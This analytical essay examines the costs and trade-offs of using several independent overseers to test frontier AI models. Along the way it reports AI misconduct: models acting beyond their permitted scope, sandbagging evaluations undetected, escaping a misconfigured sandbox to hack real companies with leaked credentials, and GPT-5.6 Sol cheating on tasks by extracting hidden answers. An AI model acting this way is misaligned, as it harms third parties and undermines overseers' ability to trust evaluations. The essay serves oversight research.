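# The costs of independent AI overseers: repeated testing, conflicting verdicts and the choice of lenient evaluators

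## Who oversees frontier AI, and what independence between overseers means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test them, and so does a growing number of outside bodies. An overseer is any outside body that judges a model or its developer. Some are evaluators, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Some are auditors, which check a developer's claims and practices against a standard or a law. Others are regulators and government institutes. Each reaches a verdict, such as a pass, a fail or a risk level.

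Debates about independence usually concern an overseer's independence from the company it examines. Overseers can also be independent of one another, which is useful because overseers who work in the same way may all overlook the same flaw. Keeping them different takes time, money and expert labour.

### The bodies that may check one model

OpenAI's own staff tested GPT-6 Astra at length before the company released it on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they ran the model through difficult conversations modelled on real use, attacked it with automated jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round its refusals) and ran alignment evaluations that could block its use inside the company. They rated its cyber capability Critical, a first for an OpenAI model. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected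 systems without a person guiding each step.

Private evaluators tested Astra too. Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads. The security-testing firm Irregular measured hacking skill and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, had mixed results, including that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The nonprofit SecureBio assessed the model's knowledge of biology. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, also works with companies' unreleased models.

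Two government institutes do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra and found that in a minority of cases it acted outside its permitted scope even when testers had spelled that scope out. These actions included simulated supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others install). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is an office of the Commerce Department. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

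These institutes can test models before release only because developers let them. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5, an earlier model, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix.

### What the law requires

Very little of this testing is compulsory. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts providers of large general-purpose models under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. The Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

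The US administration has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A binding alternative, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has been before the House since 23 July. It would set requirements for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. By 1 December, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the text and might go ahead without him, according to *November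 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The states have gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may sell or conduct audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Neither law obliges a developer to commission an audit, as the legal-news service Mondaq notes. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, an executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward, requiring the state to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

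The same order called for expert advice on tougher rules. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its main oversight proposal is that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

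Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes that requirement as the foundation of the act. The audits begin in 2028, according to a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam. New York's frontier-safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill early in 2027.

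The earliest outside check that any of these American laws requires is the Illinois audit, which is more than a year away and examines compliance. A developer could pass it without any outsider having measured how well its newest model can hack. For now, how much independent testing a model gets depends mostly on what its developer agrees to.

### Misses, false alarms and correlation

An overseer's verdict is wrong if it passes a model with a serious flaw (a miss) or fails a model without one (a false alarm).

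Suppose that two overseers examine the same models and each misses 10% of the serious flaws. If their misses are independent, both overlook the same flaw in 10% of 10% of cases, which is 1%. If the overseers are identical in method and judgement, they miss exactly the same flaws and the joint figure stays at 10%. The second overseer has then added nothing except a bill. Real pairs fall somewhere between. Write p for the rate at which each misses flaws and r for the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss together. Then:

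joint miss rate = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 5.5%, so halving the correlation from 1 leaves more than half of the original joint misses. Correlated misses are misses that tend to occur together because overseers share methods, data, staff, funders or assumptions. Decorrelation means deliberately making overseers differ so that they are less likely to miss the same things.

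Putting two teams in separate buildings does not bring r down to zero, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Suppose 90% of flaws are fairly easy to find and each team misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each team misses 55% of them. Each team's overall miss rate is still 10%. But even if the teams never speak, they jointly miss about 3.3% of flaws, over three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

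AI testing may have a hard case of this sort. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote, as NPR reported, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. If a model did this without being instructed to, staged tests would repeatedly find no problem, whoever ran them. Adding evaluators who also stage tests would help little, but an overseer who studied records of the model's ordinary use might do better.

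Independent overseers catch more flawed models than identical ones do, but they also raise more false alarms if any one overseer can hold up a release. If each overseer wrongly fails 10% of sound models, two identical overseers would hold up 10% of them, and two independent ones would hold up 19%. Requiring both to object would cut the independent pair's false alarms to 1%, but then a miss by either overseer would let a flawed model through. The value of independence therefore depends partly on the rule for combining verdicts.

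### How overseers come to share their mistakes

The most obvious route is a shared contractor, as a 2026 case shows. Irregular ran hacking exercises on models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The test environment was supposed to be offline, but OpenAI later explained that a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Semafor reported that Irregular had also invented a target company whose name happened to match the domain of a real website. The models went on to attack real organisations.

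Google's case became public last, though it dates from May. In one run, Gemini cracked a password and entered a service belonging to a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In two others, it looked the name up online, found login credentials for other companies in public repositories and used them. Google said that the model stopped each time once it identified the systems as real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. A Meta model broke into a real third-party service. Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue, but the companies announced them separately over seven weeks. Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the apparent string of breakouts was largely one supplier's problem.

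Irregular, the contractor, maintained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", since they came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right about how to count the harm, because the models entered the systems of several organisations. But the single cause matters more for judging independence, because four rival developers, each with its own security staff, depended on one firm's settings.

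The contractor and its customers apparently did not notice the error for about two months. Anthropic began reading its test transcripts on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular has said that it told the developers concerned in late July. The dates are consistent with one customer's own check alerting the contractor, which then alerted the rest, but neither company's account establishes whether this happened.

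This was shared exposure to an accident rather than a correlated miss, since nobody is known to have passed a flawed model because of it. But a contractor whose faulty environment can affect four developers' models can just as easily introduce the same error into all four sets of test results. The remedy is to use contractors who build their environments separately. The drawback is that four contractors have more chances to misconfigure something than one does, even if each mistake affects only one developer.

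Sharing test sets also makes evaluators less independent, though less visibly. Two evaluators who ask a model the same questions will both miss whatever the questions leave out, and if the developer has trained on similar material, both will get inflated scores. Evaluators can counter this by writing their own tests and keeping them private. OpenAI did something similar in-house when it took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

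Funders and career paths are harder to judge. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve evaluation organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced many of them to one network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk. He also found that some people had held roles at more than one evaluator. For example, a METR board member was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce. People who share donors and former employers may well share a view of which risks to test for. This could plausibly lead evaluators to miss the same flaws, but Bak-Coleman did not measure whether it does.

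Evaluators address concerns about their independence through disclosure. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free access to their products and keeps control of its methods, and several groups have adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) lists gaps in that standard, including recent employment, pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. California's AB 1405 is stricter about recent employment, barring auditors from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. Such rules deal with ties between an auditor and a developer, so two auditors with the same donor and the same circle of former colleagues could both comply. Only a deliberate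 effort to fund and recruit from different places would make them less likely to miss the same problems.

Training matters in a similar way, because specialists look for what their field has taught them to look for. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, call for experts in fields from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The group's companion explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), argues that outside assessment could bring a greater diversity of perspectives, approaches and expertise than internal review. The case for variety is strong in principle, but it is not yet supported by measurements showing that varied evaluators jointly miss fewer problems in frontier models.

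### The researchers' letter

Many people in the field want that variety built in. On 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators in their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Over 100 people had signed it at publication, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Jefferson Public Radio later reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed. The signatories asked every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas and to give them access equivalent to that of its own highly privileged employees. They also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation and free to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff, on the view that the public should know about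 disagreements between evaluators.

The signatories did not specify a number of organisations, and "several" could mean that each covers a different risk or that they all cover the same one. If one group covers biology and another covers hacking, the company has wider coverage, but neither group can catch what the other misses. When SecureBio and Irregular both examined Astra, for example, SecureBio could not have caught what Irregular missed. The fall from 10% to 1% requires two overseers to examine the same risk in different ways, which is more expensive.

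Having several independent overseers has four main drawbacks. The most direct is repeated testing, which takes computing time and staff attention and has to fit into a short period before release. SecureBio got four business days with Astra, while AEF-1 states that at least 20 are often necessary. Overseers who work differently will sometimes reach conflicting verdicts on the same model, and someone then has to decide how to respond. A developer who is free to choose among many overseers can pick the one it expects to be most lenient, a practice known as forum shopping. Few people can test a frontier model well, so each new team may weaken the existing ones.

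## What it costs to test the same model several times

An outside assessment costs money at every stage, from the contract to the final report. Adding a second overseer repeats some of those costs in full, but not all of them. METR's inquiry into a hacking incident in July 2026 is a useful example because METR published its terms, its timetable and an estimate of the computing it used.

### One inquiry, step by step

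In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside researchers then studied what the agents had done. Most of the steps are the same as in testing before a release, although these researchers came in after the incident.

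METR and OpenAI first had to agree on a contract. On 29 July, they settled on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was out of scope. Negotiating such terms takes lawyers' and managers' time on both sides, and a new overseer typically has to negotiate its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually give outsiders non-public information under custom contracts.

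The testers also needed a secure place to work. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. A developer can set up such a site once and reuse it for later visitors.

Computing was the largest cost with a published figure. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to a company's models), which OpenAI supplied free. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that this model came from the same family as the attackers. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deceptive analysis by its AI assistants.

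OpenAI also contributed staff time. Nine of its researchers spoke with the team in some depth, and others assembled data. The company's own investigation was much larger. Fortune (2026) put the computing cost of searching more than 7 billion logs at roughly $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips. A second outside inquiry would not have required OpenAI to repeat that search.

The evaluators' labour probably cost less than the computing. If all three people worked full-time for the four weeks between the agreement and publication, at $2,000 a day each, their labour would have cost about $120,000, less than a third of the credits' public price. METR had to cover its share from its own funds.

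Then OpenAI reviewed the draft. It could redact non-public information, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. OpenAI and METR worked out how to describe the redactions, and METR made corrections after OpenAI's comments. OpenAI would have another draft to review for each additional overseer.

This inquiry didn't hold up a release, but a test before launch can, and the delay is costly if the model proves safe. Five overseers who each need 20 business days take 20 days if they work at the same time and 100 if they take turns. But researchers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so simultaneous testers can slow one another down.

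| Cost | Who usually bears it | Effect of adding an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and access terms | Both sides | Recurs, though a standard contract would shrink it |
| Secure environment | The developer for its site, the overseer for its own systems | One site can serve several overseers, but each must still protect its own systems |
| Computing | The developer through credits, or the overseer and its funders | Recurs with every new set of tests |
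| Developer's staff time | The developer | Gathering records can happen once, but answering questions recurs |
| Overseer's labour | Donors, taxpayers or the developer as a client | Recurs |
| Review of the draft | Both sides | Recurs |
| Delay | The developer and its customers | Grows if overseers take turns or compete for access |

### What evaluations cost to run

Running an existing benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can be cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, cost an estimated $50 to $500 per model and about $1,500 for all seven agents in the study. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent on eight benchmarks.

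The cost of testing depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 with the cheapest model to $89.90 with the one that scored best. *InferenceBench* (2026) estimates that an outside researcher would pay between $70 and $1,650 to evaluate one new agent over 12 runs, including about $48 for computing hardware. These figures are the researchers' estimates, based mostly on public prices, and a developer running its own model would pay less.

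One evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports spending more than $120,000 on model access, plus 28,000 hours on specialised chips. That total covers a comparison of thousands of configurations of robot-control agents, so it is not the price of checking one model.

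All these figures exclude the cost of building the test, which can exceed the cost of running it if the test is hard. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a tougher hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Several overseers could split that cost by using the same benchmark, but this would make them somewhat less independent.

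### Which repetitions are worth paying for

Repeated tests can be useful replication, which AI agents need because their results vary from run to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that success on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to be consistent over eight runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on single runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

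Extra runs sometimes add very little. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well agents operate a computer, used AI models as judges. In early experiments, the judges' average scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs, so the researchers ran each judge once. They also ran each tested agent only once, following an earlier benchmark. They said that benchmark used single runs because a run can cost thousands of dollars and results were expected to vary little.

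Rare behaviour takes many more runs to detect. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and 300 have a 95% chance. But one evaluator could do all 300, probably more cheaply than three evaluators doing 100 each.

Another team can check the test itself. On the customer-service benchmark's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time under the original design. Any number of overseers rerunning that test would have repeated the mistake, but a team that built its own version or questioned the scoring might have noticed it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a similar case for government institutes, arguing that duplication can be important in a young field and that avoiding it completely could produce a research "monoculture".

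Rerunning a developer's published test helps check whether the developer reported it honestly, but the fourth team to rerun it learns much less than the first. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping tests, partly because most teams publish a single score rather than the full record. A team with the full record could spend its budget on new variations instead.

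Duplicate paperwork is the easiest repetition to cut. If five auditors ask for the same organisation chart, security certificate and incident log in five formats, the developer does the work five times and nobody learns anything new. Repeated requests for the underlying records can still be useful, because an auditor may find that they contradict the developer's summary.

### Five overseers, one preparation

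In an example with illustrative amounts, five overseers each assess the same model at a fixed cost of $1 million. Of that, $400,000 goes to preparation, which covers access terms, the secure environment and the developer's evidence. The other $600,000 pays for the overseer's own tests, staff and report.

If all five start from scratch, the total is 5 × $1 million, or $5 million. If the developer prepares access and evidence once for everyone, the total is $400,000 + 5 × $600,000, or $3.4 million. That saves $1.6 million, or 32%.

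More generally, let n be the number of overseers, F the cost of preparation and V the cost of each overseer's own work. Then:

saving = (n − 1) × F

share of the original bill saved = (n − 1) × F ÷ [n × (F + V)]

Adding overseers brings the share closer to F ÷ (F + V), which is 40% here, but never above it. Saving more would mean sharing some of the tests, and that would make the overseers less independent. The split between F and V matters more than the number of overseers. In an inquiry like METR's, computing and labour probably dominate, so the saving would be smaller. It could be larger for a compliance audit, where much of the work is gathering documents. (Actual savings from accepting another body's tests are a separate matter, on which older industries have evidence.)

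Preparing the evidence once for all overseers also risks leaving them with the same gaps. OpenAI first gave METR's team about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted that this left gaps, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. A sensible compromise is to share the secure site and basic records while letting each overseer ask for more.

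### More access, more ways to leak

Every overseer with deep access is another way a developer's secrets could leak. The most valuable secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Test results, details of training methods and credentials for unreleased models are sensitive too.

METR had two close calls in 2026. In March, an attacker stole an API key from a researcher's publicly reachable machine and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). That is more than the Hugging Face inquiry used. The key gave access only to public models. METR was slow to notice the theft partly because it was accustomed to heavy usage and the developer had provided the credits free.

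In May, hackers who may have been after frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their login details. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer left a database open to anyone who found the flaw. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive material but included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

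METR has since hired a security lead, increased its monitoring and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Each new overseer incurs these costs, although one that works with several developers can spread them across its projects.

The risk of a leak also grows with each overseer added. Suppose each overseer has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five has a leak is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The 2% is an assumption, as nobody has measured the real rate. The example illustrates that independence does not reduce leaks, even though it makes the overseers less likely to all miss the same problem.

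Thurnherr argues that information shared across an international network of government institutes is more likely to leak because it has more recipients. She adds that companies that lose trust in an institute may withhold information from it. She would not share unreleased models or their results with the whole network by default.

Keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of it to only part of an audit team, on-site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Five visiting teams may then add little to the risk from the developer's own employees, who already have access. But the visitors would depend more on the developer's equipment and on the data it chooses to supply.

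### Estimates for European and state rules

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI systems, which check that a system meets the Act's requirements. These rules are separate from those for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes two routes. The provider either does the assessment itself or hires a notified body, a third-party organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments.

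BSI, a British standards and certification company, is still working towards designation as a notified body but has published the fees it would charge (BSI, 2025). Its *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* lists €2,390 a day for assessing a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs and checks its products. The number of days depends on the company's size, the complexity of its systems and the maturity of its procedures. Ten days would cost €23,900, plus other fees and the provider's own preparation.

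Estimates of the Act's total burden are older and less certain. A 2021 study for the European Commission put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, then used the study's figures in a paper that led to headlines about a $36 billion cost to Europe's economy. CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, published a response (CEPS, 2021).

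Part of the dispute was whether to count the cost of a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's paper, included it. Commission staff left it out because they believed that most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both positions could be right for different companies. A company sets up the system once, so even Mueller's approach would not multiply that cost by the number of assessors.

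There appears to be no official estimate of what each audit under the state laws will cost. A US Chamber of Commerce analysis sometimes comes up in this debate, but it does not estimate the price of a frontier audit in Illinois. It concerns Colorado's SB-205, which deals with matters such as algorithmic discrimination. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. The Chamber then used an economic model to extend the effects nationwide.

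### The $600 billion claim

The best-known estimate in the American debate is that federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made the estimate, which appears in the association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

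The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener expected the federal government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over a decade. He assumed that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20% and multiplied that by a 15% productivity gain among workers who use AI, which gives a 3% saving on that spending.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. He phased this in over the decade and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of it. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, and he attributed the whole gain to preemption. The comparison makes sense only if AI would add nothing to growth while state laws remained. In its own text, CCIA claims only that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

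If preemption instead adds 20% to AI's economic gains, in line with Wagener's assumption about contractors, the tax part falls to about $112 billion and the total to about $151 billion. The 20% would still be CCIA's assumption, and no independent evidence supports it.

Wagener's estimate had already changed a lot. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had estimated savings of up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast and a larger productivity gain for contractors. That version had higher contract savings, at $65 billion, and much lower tax revenue, at $204 billion.

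Neither calculation measures duplicate testing. That would require knowing how many overseers examine the same model, what each assessment costs and how much of the work overlaps. Wagener used none of these numbers. He was also estimating the effect on the federal budget, but most of the cost of repeated tests falls on developers, evaluators and their funders.

Conflicting rules can still be a burden. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That conflict is in what the rules require, so it would remain even if every state accepted the same audit. A single national law could also require five separate evaluations. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center,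 who spoke on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which could make the rules consistent without weakening those protections.

Developers could still face different audits in different states even if Congress passes a federal AI law. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

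### Large developers and small firms

The same assessment takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $400,000 assessment costs 0.004% of revenue, and five cost 0.02%. For a firm with $5 million in revenue, one costs 8% and five cost 40%. Money is therefore unlikely to be a frontier developer's main objection to another overseer. In the weeks before launch, the time of the few employees who understand an unreleased model is harder to replace.

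Small firms would rarely face an inquiry on METR's scale. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is far more than a typical start-up could afford. Small firms are more exposed to broader laws such as the EU AI Act. Intellera's 2022 paper on what the Act would cost small firms warned that they may be less able than large companies to absorb compliance costs. Schruers made a similar point about inconsistent state rules, which he said could lead some services to withdraw from certain states.

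For such a firm, setting up a quality management system may cost more than the outside assessor. With revenue of €2 million, the firm would spend about 1.2% of it on ten days of assessment at BSI's rates and 10% on a €200,000 quality management system. Simpler requirements or a ready-made system would therefore help this firm more than cutting the number of assessors.

Small overseers, such as academic groups, government institutes and journalists, now often run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Free credits from developers fill part of the gap, but they also give the company being tested some control over how much testing overseers can do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

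## Why independent evaluators reach different verdicts

Two overseers can carefully evaluate the same model and still disagree about whether it is safe. One may have made a mistake, or they may have examined different risks, tested the same risk differently or set different thresholds for passing. Most disagreements come from six sources.

| Source | What differs between overseers | What would narrow the gap |
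|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which risks or abilities they examine | Stating what each one covered |
| Measurement | How they test and score the same thing | Exchanging code and transcripts |
| Weight | How much each result counts in the overall verdict | Publishing each result beside the total |
| Effort | How hard they work to draw out the model's best performance | Reporting scores at several levels of effort |
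| Threshold | The score at which a pass becomes a fail | Agreeing on a line, or publishing the margin |
| Chance | Which tasks and runs they happen to get | Running more tests |

Overseers can disagree even when their measurements match. Suppose overseers A and B both find that a model refuses 95% of dangerous hacking requests and 70% of dangerous biology requests. A averages the two figures and gets 82.5%. B counts biology three times as heavily and gets about 76%. If both require 80%, A passes the model and B fails it, but both would pass it if the threshold were 75%.

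### One evaluator, several scores

Even one evaluator can give the same model very different scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

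METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours but left no data for several informative long tasks. The statistical uncertainty was also large, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate.

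METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator with the same transcripts but a fixed limit of 48 hours would have passed Sol if it used the 11.3-hour figure and failed it if it used the 71-hour figure.

The second example concerns the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between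 requests and condenses long conversations.

Those two scores came from runs with different reasoning settings. With both runs at the maximum setting, the scores were almost as far apart, at 62.7% and 98.6%. Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", so the harness mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

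OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. They recommended that evaluators use these settings because ChatGPT does. ARC Prize replied, in effect, that testing all companies' models with the same minimal harness allows a fair comparison. It now publishes both scores.

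Both sides have a good argument, because the scores measure different things. A buyer comparing rival models needs a common harness. An overseer who wants to know what a model could do for a determined criminal should pay more attention to the higher score, since the criminal can use the better settings too. Confusion arises when people compare one kind of score with the other. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and much of the press, including TNW in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, compared it with 7.8% for Sol. But Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

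METR used one team and one set of tasks, and ARC Prize used the same games in both cases. Separate evaluators usually choose their own tasks, prompts, harnesses and scoring rules, so their verdicts can differ even more.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

The international network of AI safety institutes has tried to find out how much such choices matter. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya (AI Security Institute, 2026).

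Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. One test consisted of school maths problems. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 89.9% when Singapore ran the test, 94.8% when the UK ran it and 96.4% when the US ran it.

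The teams then shared their code and read one another's logs. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's answer and how much text it let the model write. After the teams aligned these choices, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The model had not changed, so most of the apparent disagreement about its ability came from the software.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions with no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The UK and US reported margins of error under half a point, so chance does not explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. The difference came mainly from how much effort the teams put into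 their prompts, and debugging could not settle how much effort is right.

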